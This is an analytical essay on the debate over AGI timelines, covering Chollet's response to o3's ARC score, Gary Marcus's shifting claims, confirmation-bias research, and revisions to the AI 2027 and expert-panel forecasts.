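In a LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on Francois Chollet's belief that LLMs are far away*, prompted by a podcast Chollet recorded in 2024, one participant guessed that models would soon solve the puzzles because they were improving so fast at mathematics and programming. By the end of that year, o3 had scored 75.7% on the puzzles.

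Chollet called o3's ARC result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that all intuitions about AI's capabilities would need updating. He said o3 could adapt to new tasks, which earlier language models could not. This was a real concession, because he had built the test and could easily have dwelt on the training puzzles or the cost, both of which he mentioned. He denied that computing power alone explained the result, but left open how much of it came from training on ARC puzzles.

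He did not concede everything. He didn't think o3 was AGI, since it failed at some very easy puzzles. He also claimed some vindication for his view that scaling up the methods of 2019 to 2023 was not enough, because he thought nobody could have got o3's result by giving GPT-4 more computing power.

Chollet then treated o3 quite differently from how Marcus had treated R1. He had long recommended "deep learning-guided program search", in which a neural network guides a search for a program that solves the problem. He thought o3 was doing something like this, but he listed two differences. Its "programs" were written in ordinary language, so a computer couldn't run them to see whether they worked, and another model had to judge them. It also depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had written or labelled, so it couldn't teach itself the way a chess program can.

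Chollet stressed that this account of o3 was speculation, and R1 soon gave reasons to doubt it. R1-Zero learned to reason without human examples of reasoning, and it answered by writing one long stretch of text, with no separate judge or search procedure. OpenAI may have built o3 differently, but a reasoning model doesn't need the machinery he described. R1 also casts doubt on his remark that o3 proved that "architecture is everything", because R1 has the same architecture as the model it started from and differs in its training.

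In January 2025 he sounded more reserved. He wrote that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest possible test of its kind, and that passing it showed only that a system had more than zero "fluid intelligence", his term for the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. In his view, a pass revealed "rather little" about how close the system was to a human. He had been saying for a year that passing the test would not amount to AGI, so he was not moving the goalposts. In the post that announced the breakthrough, he had also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the next version of the test, and it scored about 3%.

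Neither statement gives a date for AGI. Chollet did say that we can recognise it when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. In March 2026 his foundation could still invent such tasks, the games of ARC-AGI-3, though the best models closed much of the gap within six months. Chollet's criterion has the advantage that skeptics and optimists can both check it, and he announced it before he knew how soon AI would beat the next tests.

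### When "pure" entered the argument

Opponents accused Marcus of changing his claim. They said he had argued for years that language models were the wrong approach, then said he had only meant "pure" language models once they began to reason. They objected that this made anything that worked impure by definition. His defenders answered that he had never rejected deep learning. In a 2018 paper he had asked people to treat it "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many".

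His own texts settle a good part of this.

| Date | What Marcus criticised | Does it cover R1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Deep learning as a "universal solvent" | Yes, if R1 is supposed to lead to AGI by itself |
| March 2022 | "Deep learning alone", and the hope that more data would be enough | The first does, the second only partly |
| July 2024 | "The neural network approach known as generative AI" | Yes |
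| Around New Year 2025 | "Pure scaling of LLMs" | Only partly |
| February 2025 | "Pure LLMs" | Not as he used the phrase |

The defenders are right that scaling was a target from the start. The Nautilus essay has a passage on the holes in the scaling argument, and it recommends combining deep learning with symbols, not giving up deep learning. However, Marcus用 "pure" in the essay to describe deep learning and never used the phrase "pure LLM". Pure deep learning is a much larger category, and it includes R1.

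In July 2024, shortly before o1, Marcus was still criticizing generative AI as a whole. He described it as a neural network approach and wrote that it "will soon flame out" (Marcus, 2024, *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*). o1 and R1 are both generative AI in this sense, and they did not flame out.

By February 2025 Marcus was presenting the 2022 essay as a claim about "pure scaling of LLMs", and reasoning models as one of the new techniques he had called for. So the opponents' charge is partly right. His criticism of scaling does date from 2022, but the essay also doubted what neural networks could do without symbols. After reasoning models arrived, he summed up the essay mainly by the criticism of scaling, which had held up better, and he counted R1 as symbolic.

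Even the narrower wording doesn't exclude R1 as clearly as he needed. He explained "pure scaling" as "just adding more data and compute to extant LLM architectures". DeepSeek took an existing language model, kept its architecture, and added more computing power and several hundred thousand practice questions. The way it scored the answers made the difference, and the 2022 essay had not listed that among the things the field was missing.

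## Whether the skeptics showed the bias they saw in others

When Gary Marcus looked back on his 2022 essay, he described it mainly by the part that had held up. Most people do this with their old opinions, and it is notable here only because he and other skeptics complained so much about how people with short timelines handle evidence.

### The charges

In his March 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus criticised "doomers", people who warn that AI could kill or overpower humanity. Many of them wanted to slow AI down, but he argued that by announcing that language models would soon change the world, they gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and helped persuade the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He thought they mostly meant well but had accepted hype too uncritically. He also quoted the writer Casey Mock's claim that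 the doomers' forecasts had been wrong "nearly without exception".

Marcus objected partly to the style of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to improve itself rapidly in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone in 2030. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he called it a "scary and vivid manifesto" with fancy graphs, big-name authors and flourishes that reminded him of a thriller.

Marcus was harsher about chief executives, whom he accused of self-interest. When Elon Musk moved his date for superhuman AI from 2025 to 2027, Marcus wrote that Musk had done so "quietly" and that his forecasts always missed in the direction that helped his share prices.

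Marcus doesn't use the words "confirmation bias" in the March essay, although his charge that people accept hype uncritically is similar. He came closest when he accused Oliver Habryka of motivated reasoning, but that was about how Habryka had regraded his predictions for 2024, not about when AGI will arrive. He otherwise accused people of credulity, self-interest and moving their predicted dates, and confirmation bias is only one possible cause of these.

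### Research on confirmation bias and failed forecasts

In *Confirmation Bias* (1998), a review of decades of research, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson used the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes. People usually do this without noticing, so he distinguished it from the deliberate one-sidedness of a lawyer building a case.

In an experiment by Peter Wason, people were told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and had to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. These also fit, so they grew more confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. They could have discovered this by trying a set they expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 3.

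Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one that it did not. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and afterwards both sides said they held their original views more strongly.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. Experts who had been wrong often said that the event had nearly happened, that something unforeseeable had got in the way, or that they were right and only the timing was off. Any of these can be true, but experts whose predictions had come true were much less inclined to wonder whether they had just been lucky.

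Tetlock also asked some experts in advance how likely an event would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Those who turned out to be wrong changed their minds less than they should have, given their earlier estimates.

### How far the reports should have moved anyone

The same method gives a rough estimate of how much the November 2024 reports should have changed anyone's timeline. The inputs are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

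Suppose that reports like these were 90% likely in a world where AGI is decades away and 60% likely in one where it is only years away. The second figure is fairly high because the scaling laws already implied diminishing returns, and because some people at the laboratories had enormous hopes for the next models. Someone who had thought the two worlds equally likely should then have put the chance of long timelines at

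(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%

The result depends on where a person started.

| Chance of long timelines before the reports | After the reports |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 95% | 97% |

People who start with very different views will still disagree widely later, even if they all reason perfectly. So someone who was still a skeptic or still an optimist in December 2024 was not necessarily biased.

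A skeptic can easily focus on the 90% chance of seeing such reports if he is right, and forget to ask how likely they would be if he were wrong. To go from 50% to 90% confidence in long timelines, he would have to think the reports had only a 10% chance if timelines were short.

Another mistake is to count the same news several times. Three independent reports of this strength would raise a 50% belief to 77%, but if the same few employees talked to all three newsrooms, the belief should rise only to about 60%, as it would after one report. Marcus's headline *CONFIRMED* referred to diminishing returns, and the reports were better evidence for those than for any AI timeline.

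### Trusting insiders

In a commentary for Fortune (2025), Marcus wrote that the first signs of a wall came from "industry leaks from people like famed investor Marc Andreessen". Andreessen had spoken openly on a podcast, so his remarks were not a leak.

In July 2026, when several chief executives claimed that the singularity had arrived, Marcus advised his readers to ignore them. He wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that in the modern era "making outlandish claims is practically in the job description". He thus tended to believe industry leaders about limits but not about progress.

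A good defence of this is that a person who speaks against his own interest deserves more trust than one who is advertising. This applies to Satya Nadella's remarks about scaling laws, since Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI. It applies much less to Ilya Sutskever, whose start-up stood to gain if scale stopped mattering, and not at all to anonymous employees, whose interests outsiders cannot check.

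*‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025), a Fortune article about how the backlash against AI was "validating" Marcus, quoted Sam Altman's remark about bubbles that smart people get overexcited "about a kernel of truth". Altman was conceding the overexcitement, against his own interest, but also claiming that there was something real to be excited about. People who repeat the remark can lose that second claim.

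Marcus has sometimes relied on weaker evidence than a leak. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 13 November that "nobody will be surprised" if code written by generative AI turned out to have caused a massive Microsoft outage. He gave no evidence that it had. In the same post, he cited a $10 billion cost for developing the Claude 5.5 models, a figure he took from a post on X. The suggestion and the figure may both prove correct, but he would have criticized a journalist who accepted good news about AI on so little evidence.

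Marcus can also be careful in weighing what insiders say. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on television that humans might be gone in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the forecast but defended Coxon against false claims about his career. He thought Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies were thinking, but that some of Coxon's other claims were outside his expertise. By this standard, the employees who talked about Orion were reliable about their colleagues' disappointment but not about the limits of deep learning.

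People on the other side had their own convenient sources, such as SemiAnalysis's unsourced account of Claude 3.5 Opus. The case for *AI 2027* depended less on leaks. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland recalled that when they started writing, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so developers mainly had to train it for those. Outsiders can dispute that judgement using public models.

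### Stretching a claim afterwards

In February 2025 Marcus counted the lack of a second leap after GPT-4 in his essay's favour. He admitted that he had been "agnostic" in 2022 about how many leaps would follow, and that the essay "didn’t specifically say" there would be only one, but he called the outcome "broadly consistent" with his warnings. An agnostic essay would also have been consistent with two more leaps. He also credited the essay with foreseeing that companies would crowd together at the top and cut prices, although he wrote that he had only really spelled this out in later articles, in 2023 and early 2024.

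He does deserve credit for those later articles. In 2023, when OpenAI was still far ahead, he predicted that AI companies would lack protection from competitors, fight price wars and struggle to make profits. Much of that forecast has held up.

But his explanation of the market's fall in November 2026 is looser. He attributed it to the "Huang Affair", which left Nvidia with an interim chief executive, and to the "Blue Wave" in the American midterm elections. Neither follows from the weaknesses of language models. Three days later, Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, argued that Nvidia could never have sustained its growth because most of its customers were not profiting from its chips. He may be right, but Nvidia had just reported that its revenue had doubled in a year. If any fall in share prices confirms the theory, whatever the cause, the theory has become very hard to refute.

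*AI 2027* had a similar problem with its title. According to Lifland, 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when the project began in early 2024, but his median had "slipped somewhat further back" by the time it was published in April 2025. The team kept the year partly because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. They all still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

A forecast's most likely year can be well before its median. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, and 10% each to 2029 and 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster sees an 80% chance of a later year, and the median is 2030. Readers who saw only the title would have greatly overestimated the authors' confidence.

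The *AI 2027* team made this distinction from the start, not afterward to save the forecast. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, notes that they had presented 2027 as the most likely date and that some of the team expected later ones. Lifland also said they wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them look overconfident. Still, *AI 2027* and *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* both have titles bolder than their texts, and both got much of their attention from those titles.

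### Marking one's own work

Marcus has usually rated his own predictions highly. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, Marcus (2024) reviewed seven predictions he had made about GPT-4 in December 2022 and wrote, "Essentially all have proven correct". He added that all seven of his predictions for 2024 had held firm, with more than four months of the year left. Habryka later scored the same seven below 50%. In February 2025, Marcus called his 2022 essay "bang on" in most respects.

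A forecaster who marks his own work decides what ambiguous words meant, which outcomes to include and when to stop counting. The last two choices matter a great deal in Marcus's news round-ups. In January 2026, his *Let’s be honest, Generative AI isn’t going all that well* offered "a sampling of recent news", "all long anticipated by this newsletter". It covered untrustworthy answers, memorisation, weak economic value and disappointing scaling, and included a finding that AI could do only about 2.5% of the jobs in a test called the Remote Labor Index. The items may all be accurate, but a collection of things he expected can't show how often he was wrong. Wason's subjects collected evidence in a similar way when they kept trying sets of numbers that fitted their guess.

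Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own predictions, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026. They estimated, very roughly, that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on track. At 65% of the predicted pace, progress expected to take two years would take just over three.

The authors were also grading themselves, and they had some freedom in how they combined very different measures into one percentage. But the result was below 100%, and they had published numbers in advance, so anybody could redo the sums, which makes their grade easier to check than a claim that an essay was "bang on".

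Other forecasters have found mistakes in the opposite direction. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI, scored ten forecasts for 2026 five months early. By March, the blog's forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already seemed "clearly too conservative". The forecaster had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and at first thought this had clearly failed too, but found the result more ambiguous after checking. Admitting to having underestimated AI progress doesn't weaken the case for worrying that it will be fast, so this admission is easier for someone with that worry to make than Lifland and Kokotajlo's.

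### Admitting a mistake

Marcus wrote in February 2025 that "In hindsight, I wrote the essay too soon". He explained that "the world wasn’t ready" for what he had to say, which puts the fault with his readers. His statement resembles the timing excuse that Tetlock heard from his experts, but Marcus had given no date, so he was not conceding that a predicted event had come late.

He had already admitted mistakes about Deep Research and OpenAI's investors. His clearest admission came in November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, where he wrote that he had not got everything right. He was "really surprised" that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected.

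Marcus said in August 2024 that the collapse of the bubble might be imminent, and it still hadn't happened when he wrote about it again 27 months later. Musk's date, which Marcus complained about, had slipped by two years. Marcus had hedged with "may" and told his readers about the delay, which he says Musk did not do. Even so, it is odd that he treated Musk's delay as a disgrace and his own, which was about as long, as a surprise.

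Marcus also used a defence that Tetlock would recognise, that he had been right about the substance and wrong about the timing. He wrote that the economics of generative AI "obviously never made sense" and that the hard part was guessing when everyone else would notice. He may be right, since bubbles can last for years after somebody correctly identifies them. But the timing mattered, because investors who trusted the warning in 2024 would have missed two years of gains. He also admitted the error in a week when shares were falling, when the admission hurt him least. Three days later he wrote that the bubble looked to have popped.

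His admissions are mostly about money and about one product, and seldom concern his central claim that neural networks without symbols can't reason reliably. In the March 2026 essay he reprinted a long passage from the previous summer on what language models could not do. He had written that they couldn't tell the time or follow the rules of chess, had no stable model of the world, and couldn't outcompete human scientists at anything beyond menial work such as "autocomplete for coding". He also wrote that expecting solutions to all of this within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief", which sets a testable deadline between the summers of 2027 and 2028. But he did not review the list to see whether any item had changed since he wrote it.

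Kokotajlo admitted a miss more plainly, though he also defended himself. According to Antena 3, he wrote on X that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. He added that the authors' forecasts had already been later than 2027 when they published it, and had since become a little later still. This second point makes the miss smaller, and Lifland's account supports it, at least for Kokotajlo himself.

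### Changing a forecast

The authors of *AI 2027* have changed their dates several times.

| When | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI, as the project began | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median at publication | somewhat later than 2027 |
| January 2026 | AI that can program by itself | early 2030s |
| January 2026 | superintelligence | 2034 |
| November 2026 | AI that can match an AI laboratory's researchers | some time in 2027 |

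The last row comes from *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026), a blog post that summarises an update by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The rows describe different achievements, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. But a machine that can do a laboratory researcher's whole job should be at least as hard to build as one that can program by itself, so the group's dates seem to have moved at least three years earlier in about ten months.

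Skeptics can reasonably distrust any single date if the evidence can move a forecast back several years and then forward again this quickly. However, these forecasters did not hide the changes, and someone who only wanted to protect an old belief would have had no reason to move towards the skeptics in January.

Marketing AI Institute's *Moving Back the Timeline for AGI. Here’s Why* lists Marcus among the skeptics who claimed victory when Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians back to around 2030. Marcus was right that 2027 looked too early for AGI, but 2030 was still much closer to Kokotajlo and Lifland's old view than to the "10-20 years" he mentioned in March. If the move to 2030 counted in the skeptics' favor, the later move back towards 2027 should count against them.

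Marcus's own position has changed little. In June 2024 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil told him that he still expected AGI by 2029. Marcus (2024) replied, "Kudos to him for staying strong to his position", and repeated his own forecast that AGI would not arrive by then. That was generous to an opponent, but holding firm is admirable only if the evidence hasn't changed. By contrast, when Altman told TIME in September 2026 that he had only recently begun to think superintelligence might be near, Marcus called it a whopper. He pointed out that Altman had said thirteen months earlier that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. These statements barely conflict, because a PhD is some way short of superintelligence. Marcus had made a better case in July, when he noted that Altman was already writing about the singularity in 2025.

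Someone who lengthened their timeline because of the November reports should have shortened it again as later results came in. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the progress of the next two years was half as likely if timelines are long as if they are short. Someone who put 60% on long timelines after the reports should then have fallen to 43%. Marcus gives no probability, so he could have made an adjustment of this size without anyone knowing. His forecast for 2029 may also still prove correct.

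Other skeptics changed their minds in public, as Ege Erdil and François Chollet did.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A survey of many experts is better evidence about a group than the habits of a few writers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly asks for forecasts from a panel of AI experts and from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers the institute's survey from that April and May.

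The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which helps explain why these dates are so much later than those in *AI 2027*.

The experts' median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance of that, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. This figure is approximate because the medians come from separate questions, but without the condition the experts' median would be later than 2050. Long timelines are therefore an ordinary view among experts, and people can hold them without accepting Marcus's arguments.

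*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is the best evidence that people with longer timelines have tended to err in one direction. It doesn't prove confirmation bias, because experts may be slow to notice new results or cautious about predicting high scores. They can also underestimate benchmark results and still be right about AGI if the tests leave out whatever makes most jobs difficult.

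The institute's finding also doesn't show that the short-timeline forecasters were well calibrated. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than its authors later measured. The experts underestimated progress, so a reader who discounts only one of the two forecasts is likely to repeat the error in the other.

### Who profits from short timelines

The skeptics' main defence is that the two sides have unequal incentives and so don't deserve equal scrutiny. An AI company that persuades investors AGI is near can raise money and recruit staff more easily. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic is apparently the only AI company with an official AGI timeline. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Marcus wrote in November 2026 that the company was about to go public and had hoped for a valuation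 of $2 trillion.

AI companies' motive to predict AGI soon is a good reason to give their announcements little weight. If a company would predict AGI soon whether or not it was coming, the prediction shouldn't change anyone's beliefs. But many skeptics go further and treat the hype as evidence that AGI is far off. That doesn't follow, because a company can have a motive to say something true.

The defence is also weaker against the people Marcus calls doomers. The technology critic Paris Marx has dismissed apocalyptic scenarios as a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products seem more powerful. wennerberg shares some of the skeptics' puzzlement but takes the researchers at their word and presumes that the industry has not compromised them. wennerberg quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade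 above 10%. A company would be very unlikely to advertise its product that way. Marcus says the doomers mostly had good intentions, so he can't attribute their forecasts to greed.

Skeptics have something at stake too. Marcus runs a reader-supported newsletter, though its income must be tiny compared with Anthropic's. His reputation probably matters more, since famous people mocked him for years over a single essay. He ended his February 2025 defence of that essay by saying he had written the defence on his birthday, "because there is no sweeter gift than vindication". Anyone who has waited that long to be proved right will find it hard to read an ambiguous leak neutrally.

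### What a few writers cannot show

On this record, Marcus did much of what he criticised. He relied on convenient sources, gave his essay credit for things it had not predicted, and marked himself generously. He also admitted some mistakes and was more careful than Musk to tell readers when events had not gone as he expected. *AI 2027* did better at publishing numbers and changing them openly, but its title gave readers an earlier date than its lead author believed.

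But this comparison depends on whom one chooses. The skeptics look like the more honest camp if one compares Erdil and Chollet, who revised their views, with Musk, but the less honest one if one compares Marcus with Lifland, who helped publish an unflattering grade for his own scenario. Prominent writers may also be more certain than others in their camp, because a confident headline attracts more readers than a small change in probability.

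Even Marcus's texts don't show what he was thinking. A columnist who collects only favourable evidence may be fooling himself, or he may be deliberately making a case, as Nickerson's lawyer does. To find out whether skeptics as a group are more biased, a researcher would have to repeat Tetlock's experiment. The researcher would choose forecasters from both camps before the next disputed result, ask each how likely that result would be if their own view were wrong, and then check how much they changed their minds.
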